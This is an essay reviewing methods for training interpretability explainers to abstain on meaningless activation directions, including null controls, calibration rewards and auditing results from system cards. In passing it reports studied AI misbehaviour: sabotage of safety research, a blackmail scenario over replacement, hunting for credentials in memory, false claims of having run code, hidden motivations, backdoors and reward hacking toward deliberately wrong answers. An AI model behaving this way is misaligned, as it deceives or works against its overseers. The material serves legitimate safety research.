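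The explainer's probability that a direction is null also depends on how common null directions were in training. For example, an explainer trained on 30 percent null directions might give a direction a 60 percent chance of being null, which is odds of 1.5. If only 10 percent of the directions in a dictionary are null, we can use Bayes' rule to correct for the difference by multiplying these odds by (0.1/0.9)/(0.3/0.7). The corrected odds are 0.39, or a probability of 28 percent.

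Researchers could label each vector by writing descriptions of it and testing whether any of them works on new text. Labels based only on how a vector was made could be wrong, because a random direction may have a description that works and a learned latent may have none. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reviews a similar method for chatbots, R-Tuning, which builds training examples around the boundary of what a model seems to know.

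But a failed description doesn't prove there was nothing to describe. Li and colleagues examined 100 cases in which the judge found no similarity between the explainer's description and the label. In about 44 percent, the label itself was wrong or unclear. For example, one latent was active on phrases such as "rather than", which the explainer correctly described as comparisons and contrasts, while Neuronpedia's label was about computational processes. The judge's assessment was wrong in 11 percent of cases, and in 18 percent the latent was active too rarely to describe well. Only about 27 percent were plain errors by the explainer. Treating all these mismatches as evidence of meaningless directions would have taught the explainer to abstain on many real features.

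More evidence per latent should make the labels better. Zhuo and colleagues let their explainer answer "Uninterpretable". They show it five passages that activate the latent most strongly and five drawn at random, along with the latent's effect on next-token predictions. The explainer's answers could serve as labels once someone has checked them against directions known to mean nothing.

The null and meaningful examples should also be as alike as possible in everything except meaning. Itai and colleagues computed directions for abstention in the language model Qwen3-4B, using either pairs of questions that differed in a single phrase or sets of questions from unrelated sources. The directions from matched pairs had a consistently larger effect on abstention, presumably because they captured fewer irrelevant differences. Adding these directions in the middle layers made the model abstain more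 often, while adding random vectors had no effect. But the model also abstained more on questions it could answer, so steering alone isn't a substitute for learning when to abstain.

### Rewards that make abstaining worthwhile

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its answers. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing is always a better strategy than abstaining. Most benchmarks also favor guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular ones, and only one gave even partial credit for "I don't know".

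Training on correctness seems to have had this effect in practice. *AbstentionBench* tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on questions that mostly had no definite answer. Fine-tuning for reasoning lowered the abstention rate by 24 percent on average, and larger models were hardly better than small ones. A carefully written system prompt helped, but didn't solve the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, yet often fail to abstain when it isn't. These models failed to abstain at least partly because they didn't use information they already had.

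*TruthRL* (2025) rewards a right answer with 1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above one half. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses as a baseline a method called ERT, which draws a different confidence target for each question and sets the penalty for an error using Kalai and colleagues' proposed formula. An explainer trained with ERT could take the target as part of its prompt, so the same explainer could give tentative labels to someone browsing a dictionary and only firm ones to a safety auditor.

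The model could learn to abstain on everything. Common training methods sample several outputs for each question and reinforce those that score above their average. If all of them abstain, they all score 0, so none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that group. With eight outputs and an abstention probability of 0.95, this happens in 66 percent of groups. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues that the usual penalty for drifting from the original model can fail at the same time. Explainers seem especially prone to this, because most of their descriptions would fail early in training and abstaining would quickly look best.

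To limit needless abstention, *CalibraRL* (2026) gives a model less reward for "I don't know" when more of its other answers to the same question are right. An explainer trained this way would get less reward for abstaining on a direction if several of its sampled descriptions of that direction had passed a test.

### Scoring the explainer's confidence

Another way to avoid this collapse is to have the explainer always write a description and state a confidence, and let separate software hide descriptions with low confidence. The confidence has to be trained, since Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp found that the numbers activation oracles write are useless. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

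y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. For a null vector, every description is wrong and the reward is −q², so the best confidence is 0.

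Some versions of this reward would favor deliberately wrong answers. If the reward used the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome instead of the squared error, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. The squared error has the same problem if correctness counts for too little. If y has a weight of only ½, an answer with a 30 percent chance of being right earns 0.15 − 0.21 = −0.06 on average, which is again less than the 0 earned by a deliberate error.

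*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only on squared error learned to give wrong answers and state almost no confidence in them. Its accuracy fell from 31 percent to 0.55 percent, but its calibration error was only 0.009. With two rewards that also counted correctness, accuracy reached 63 and 72 percent.

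Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the training set contained something close to null controls. Their method reduced calibration error to 0.03, compared with 0.37 under a reward for correctness alone, while accuracy barely changed (62.1 percent instead of 63.0). On six other datasets, the improvement was smaller but still large, from 0.46 to 0.21. An explainer trained this way could likewise be well calibrated on the kinds of nulls it saw in training but overconfident on new ones.

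All of these rewards have been tested on written questions, but there seems to be no published test of them on an explainer of activations.

### A separate predictor of bad explanations

A separate model can judge the explainer's output. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) trained a second model to predict when an explainer's output would be poor. They worked with Shapley values, which score each input feature by how much it changes a model's output, averaged over combinations of the other features. With d features, an exact calculation takes 2ᵈ runs of the model, while a trained explainer needs only one but can be wrong. For a negative review of a pizzeria, the trained explainer missed the words "not amazing" and highlighted "Better than" by mistake.

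They tried two ways to detect such errors. One trains 20 copies of the explainer from different random seeds and measures how much their scores disagree. The other trains a small network to predict the squared difference between the quick explanation and a slower one based on sampling. They then set a threshold on separate data so that a chosen share of explanations passes. With half the explanations passing, the average error fell from 0.11 to 0.07 for a model that classifies reviews and from 0.032 to 0.007 for one that detects toxic text. For both models, the small network ranked explanations almost as well as the true errors would.

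Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace each explanation in the rejected half with a weighted average of the quick explanation and the slow one, rather than abstaining. The equivalent for a direction would be to run the full pipeline of examples and tests before abstaining. Their predictor can't currently detect when an explanation is meaningless, because Shapley values exist for every input, even in a network with random weights. To detect meaningless directions, its training data would have to include nulls.

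A separate predictor can be worse than stated confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a second language model to judge the answers of the model trained on correctness. On familiar questions, its calibration error was 0.07, close to the 0.03 of their own method. On the other datasets, its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.58, versus 0.68 for stated confidence.

The predictor should have access to the activation as well as the explanation. Dingeto retrained the language model Pythia-160M so that chosen facts about the text stayed easy to read from its activations. A new probe on these activations then separated an NLA's true claims about those facts from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the retraining. The probe still reached 0.95 on explanations that were edited to contain lies but kept a good reconstruction score. This is direct evidence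 from an activation explainer, but it covers only facts chosen in advance, and the method requires changing the model under study.

### A recipe to try

The following recipe is a proposal. Its parts have precedents, but nobody appears to have tested the combination, and its numbers are starting points. The training set could look like this:

| Share | Vectors | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | latents with a description that passes on new text | the description |
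| 20% | planted directions and activation differences with a known meaning | the known meaning |
| 15% | random directions with the covariance of real activations | no supported explanation |
| 15% | probe directions fitted to shuffled labels | no supported explanation |

All vectors should have the same length, and each group should be spread evenly over the layers, so that neither gives the answer away.

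To check the labels, several models write five descriptions of each latent and each null vector. A simulator uses each description to predict one number per passage. The description that scores best on 100 passages is scored again on 400 new ones, because the best of five useless descriptions would reach a correlation of about 0.12 on the first 100 by luck. On 400 passages, a useless description has an average correlation of 0 with a standard error of 0.05. The passages come from several sources and cover the whole range of dot products, since a description that fits the top examples can fail on the rest. Latents that score above 0.3 keep their description, nulls that score below 0.1 keep their label, and all other vectors are left out.

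Supervised training then minimizes

−log p(s | v) − (1/T) log p(E | v)

where s is the yes-or-no field and T is the number of tokens in the description. Null vectors only get the first term. Dividing by T keeps a description of 20 tokens from outweighing the single token that decides whether to abstain.

In a second stage, the explainer describes every vector and states its confidence instead of answering yes or no. Training uses the reward from Damani and colleagues, with y set to 0 for all nulls. Software then shows "no supported explanation" whenever the confidence is below the threshold for the chosen error penalty.

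As a first check, researchers can train the same explainer with the vector replaced by a constant. Its loss on the yes-or-no field should not fall below 0.61 nats. A lower loss would mean that something else in the prompt reveals the answer.

### How the training could go wrong

The explainer may learn to detect noise instead of meaninglessness. Rivera and Africa's models rejected most random vectors but also missed nearly all concept vectors from some unfamiliar methods. Researchers can test for this by retraining the explainer with one kind of null or one kind of meaningful vector left out, then measuring its errors on that kind. The explainer may also largely ignore the layer number. When Li and colleagues removed the number from the prompt or gave a false one, about three quarters of the tokens in the descriptions stayed the same. If a direction has a meaning in one layer and none in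 another, an explainer that ignores the layer number can't be right about both.

The explainer may also abstain on features that are real but rare. The rarest latents in the error analysis by Li and colleagues were active on fewer than one token in 100,000. A random sample of 400 passages with 100 tokens each would probably contain no active token, so every description would fail. Finding 100 examples could require searching 10 million tokens or more. If the search finds too few, the latent should be left out of training, because labeling it as null would teach the explainer to treat rare latents as meaningless.

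Finally, the explainer may avoid the penalty for errors by being vague, as Bazzani and Mossing's NLA did. Training might discourage this by counting a description as right only if it also fits its own direction better than 19 others that are active on similar text. "Words in formal writing" would fit all 20 about equally well, so it would pass only about one time in 20. But this test could lead explainers to add distinctive details that happen to help a description pass, as reconstruction does, so each claim in the description would still need its own check on new text.

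## The arguments for and against abstaining

Even a well-trained explainer will sometimes abstain on a direction that has a meaning, so abstention needs a justification. The usual one is that a false explanation harms an auditor more than a missing one. An auditor with no explanation is no worse off than before, but a false explanation may lead them to look for something that isn't there, or convince them that they understand a behavior and can stop looking.

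Readers also can't tell from a fluent explanation how often the same tool writes one for a direction that means nothing. People who examined BERT found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons, but someone who saw only a neuron's label wouldn't know that.

People often pass labels on in bulk without their scores. Suppose 30,000 of a dictionary's 100,000 latents mean nothing but have labels anyway, and one in 1,000 of those labels mentions deception. A search for "deception" then returns 30 meaningless latents, perhaps alongside 20 that do respond to deception.

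A label can also support a much larger conclusion. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on capabilities and safety tests published with the model, describes a training task in which a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A latent labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic then discussed the danger of teaching a model to ignore a restriction that it internally represents as morally wrong. That concern depends on the label being right. Anthropic printed the latent's top examples so that readers could check the label, but top examples also misled the BERT readers.

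### A score instead of an abstention

One alternative is to give every direction a description and a score, and let users choose the threshold. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and the explainer has no information about that. Users who want abstentions can have software apply a threshold to the scores, but a score can't be recovered from an abstention. Abstaining can also hide information, since activation oracles that wrote a useless answer often still ranked the secret word first among the candidates.

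This is a good reason to store the score, but a weaker reason to show a description regardless of the score. A score protects users only if it is low when there is nothing to find, and several scores in use aren't.

Numbers can also look more exact than they are. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that NLA explanations showed signs of evaluation awareness in 16 percent of cases in a test of destructive coding, on 26 percent of problems in a coding benchmark and in less than 1 percent of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that a figure of 20 percent wouldn't mean the model believes 20 percent of the time that it is being tested. They sampled 50 tokens per transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grader flagged any of the 50 explanations, a rule they call arbitrary. If the grader wrongly flagged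 one explanation in 1,000, independently each time, this rule would flag 5 percent of transcripts, or 39 percent if they sampled 500 tokens from each.

They recommend using the figures only to compare evaluations or conditions. Most users won't work this out themselves, so a tool that reports scores still needs a default threshold tested on nulls.

### Random networks still compute something

Heap and colleagues raise the possibility that explanations of a random network are faithful. Such a network still performs a basic computation, such as preserving or amplifying the sparse structure of its input, and a sparse autoencoder may describe this correctly. If so, an explainer that abstained on the "record" latent would withhold a true description only because the network was untrained.

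The argument holds for that latent, but it doesn't justify descriptions like "recipes" in the toy example, which fit a random direction's top examples but not the direction itself.

A true description can also mislead a reader who assumes it describes something the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. An explainer could abstain on individual claims instead of whole vectors. It could report that a latent is active on the word "record" but abstain on whether the network learned this, because answering that requires a comparison with a randomized network. Heap and colleagues recommend making that comparison routine.

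### Exploration needs leads

Exploratory tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, and an explainer that abstains whenever its confidence is low will withhold some good ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework, along with systems without a fixed distribution of inputs and studies of what people understand.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example of a useful lead. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that answer. The researchers then used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each latent contributes to an output, and the graphs supported this account. They also argue that a lead nobody asked for is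 stronger evidence than an answer to a direct question, because the question gives the explainer something plausible to guess.

This is the best argument against strict abstention, but it assumes that someone will check the leads and that checking them takes little effort. Claims about what a model believed are often impossible to check directly. Leads also take up attention. When auditing agents could search the pretraining data of a deliberately misaligned model, an NLA didn't help them, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it as almost a distraction from the search.

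Looking for recurring themes reduces the risk, but an explainer that tends to give the same wrong answer, such as Qwen3-235B's "apple", will repeat that answer too. A theme that recurs at ten tokens is good evidence only if it recurs less often in explanations of nulls. An explainer could still offer unsupported leads if it marked them as guesses.

### Better methods and useful methods

Abstention may be a temporary fix for bad tools. The forum post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* points out that the training reward depends only on whether the reconstructor can use a claim, so there is no penalty for being unfaithful. If the reward is at fault, researchers should fix it instead of training the explainer to abstain. Flow-NLA gives this view some support because it made fewer false claims, though most of its claims were still unsupported or contradicted.

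*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one method at a time. Recognizing this makes them easier to apply consistently. Better methods also can't give meaning to a vector of noise, so even a perfect explainer would have to abstain when given one.

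Another view is that an interpretability tool only needs to be useful. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation, then had AI auditors look for it without access to the training data. Auditors with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent for those without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. On this view, it may not matter much that many of a tool's sentences are false if it makes auditors at least four times as likely to find a hidden motivation.

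*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares this pragmatic aim but warns that a test of usefulness also needs a null. In the auditing test, the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the motivation. It might have mentioned the motivation whatever vector it received. NLAs for a later layer didn't mention the central concept, which suggests that the activations mattered, but explanations of random vectors would be a more direct control. An auditor can ignore this problem if they only want to discover the motivation, but not if they want to claim that the model was thinking about it at a particular word.

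A tool that helps with one task may not help with another. Karvonen and colleagues chose their three tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games, but none helped predict how a prompt edit would change a model's behavior.

### Browsing a dictionary

For someone browsing a feature dictionary, a missing label can do more harm than a false one. People find latents by searching for words, so a latent without a label won't appear in the results, while a false label does little harm if the examples are next to it. The arguments for scores and for exploration are therefore convincing here. A dictionary's website can show doubtful labels as guesses and let users hide them.

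The case for abstention is stronger when people download the labels to use in other programs. Li, Guo and colleagues, for example, trained their explainer on Neuronpedia's labels, some of which were wrong or unclear. A downloaded file should leave doubtful labels blank by default and keep the guesses in a separate column.

### When "nothing found" becomes "nothing there"

In a safety audit, a false explanation can lead to a wasted investigation or wrongly reassure people about a model. Abstention can also wrongly reassure them if they assume that a direction has no meaning because the tool found none.

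In Anthropic's auditing test, at least 85 percent of attempts with an NLA missed a motivation that was certainly there. Suppose an auditor starts with a 50 percent belief that a model has a hidden motivation. An audit finds it 15 percent of the time if it exists and never gives a false alarm. After one audit that finds nothing, the probability of a hidden motivation is

(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5) = 0.46

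so the audit has barely changed anything. Ten such audits would lower the probability to 16 percent if each had an independent 15 percent chance of success. But if the tool can't express the motivation at all, repeating the audit won't help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with an implanted backdoor may be unable to put its trigger into words, even when other methods can detect the trigger.

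An NLA can also miss something the model has written. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and learns a secret it could use to blackmail him. The model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a grader that read the text. One reason is that the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. If the suspicion appears at 20 of 4,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 has only a 22 percent chance of including one of them. Reading every token of a long transcript is impractical because the NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Sampling doesn't fully account for the misses, though, because the suspicion was missing even from the NLA's explanations of tokens right next to where the model wrote it.

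The same misreading is possible without any interpretability tool. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reprints test results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Given a transcript to continue in which it was already sabotaging safety research, the model actively continued the sabotage in only 2 of 1,482 samples. It rarely mentioned that it might be in a test, but when asked, it could reliably distinguish the tests from real use. The institute therefore cautioned that it couldn't be confident the model would behave as well in deployment as it did in the tests.

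### Three kinds of empty answer

An explainer may have no explanation because the vector has no content, because it has content the explainer can't describe, or because there is too little evidence to decide. These cases call for different responses, so the output should distinguish them.

Distinguishing them requires three checks. The first compares the vector with matched nulls on a test that needs no description, such as how much removing the direction changes the network's output. The second tests candidate descriptions on new text. The third runs both tests on planted features that are about as rare and weak, to measure how often the tests would detect a real feature.

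| Output | Differs from nulls? | Does a description pass? | Would the tests detect a similar planted feature? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | yes | yes | – | use it for the claim tested |
| Content without a description | yes | no | – | try probes or interventions |
| No content found | no | no | usually | move on, but report the detection rate |
| Not enough evidence | no | no | rarely | collect more examples |

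The directions that detect three-digit codes belong in the second row, since they clearly affect the network but the passage generator couldn't find the codes. A latent that is active on one token in 100,000 would usually go in the last row if the researcher had only a small sample of text. A random direction should normally get "no content found". That result can only mean that the direction has no more content than the nulls, because nearly every direction correlates slightly with something.

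In an audit, the output also needs to include how much the tool examined. It could read, "The tool examined 50 of 4,000 tokens at one layer and found no sign of evaluation awareness. The same procedure detects 30 percent of cases in which the model wrote that it suspected a test." A reader is unlikely to conclude from this that the model suspected nothing. The 30 percent rate may still be too high for suspicions the model hides, because it might represent those differently.

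### How Anthropic qualifies its explanations

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic writes that it "experimented with" activation oracles and other interpretability methods. In the April card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic warns that the verbalizer may confabulate details, but also writes that consistent mentions of a concept, especially at several tokens, are "solid evidence" that the model represents it. That claim is too strong without a comparison with nulls.

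The same card reports a limited result well, leaving open whether Mythos Preview knew it was explicitly wrong to search a running program's memory for login credentials. Anthropic wrote that neither the latents nor the verbalizer gave clear evidence that the model knew this, though both indicated that it knew the actions might be unsafe.

In its May summary, Anthropic calls false explanations the most important limitation of NLAs. It also says that claims about a model's reasoning are harder to verify than claims about the text, and that it tries to corroborate findings before fully trusting them.

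Two later cards, one for Opus 5 (July) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September), don't repeat the warning in their sections on NLA findings. Both say that the activations came from an early version of the model. Their detailed examples mostly use words like "suggested" and "indicated", but their lists of findings are less hedged. One item in the September list begins "The model thinks some caveat matters" and doesn't mention that an NLA could have invented the thought.

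In one of the September examples, the model claimed that a game strategy had won "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. The transcript alone shows that the claim was false, but the evidence that the model knew this comes from the NLA.

The way Anthropic collects these findings could also produce false ones. A Claude-based investigator reads the NLA's explanations and looks for places where they differ from what the model wrote or go beyond it. Claude then groups the findings, and people review the groups. Because the investigator is looking for differences, it may find some that the NLA made up. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post about an earlier card, raises the concern that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. Anthropic ran the investigator on transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning.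 Also running it on ordinary transcripts would help show how often it reports a hidden thought when nothing is wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the NLA paper, note that most case studies in system cards don't compare findings from the tools with what someone could learn from the transcript alone. They suggest that future investigators state which information was visible in the transcript and which came only from the tools.
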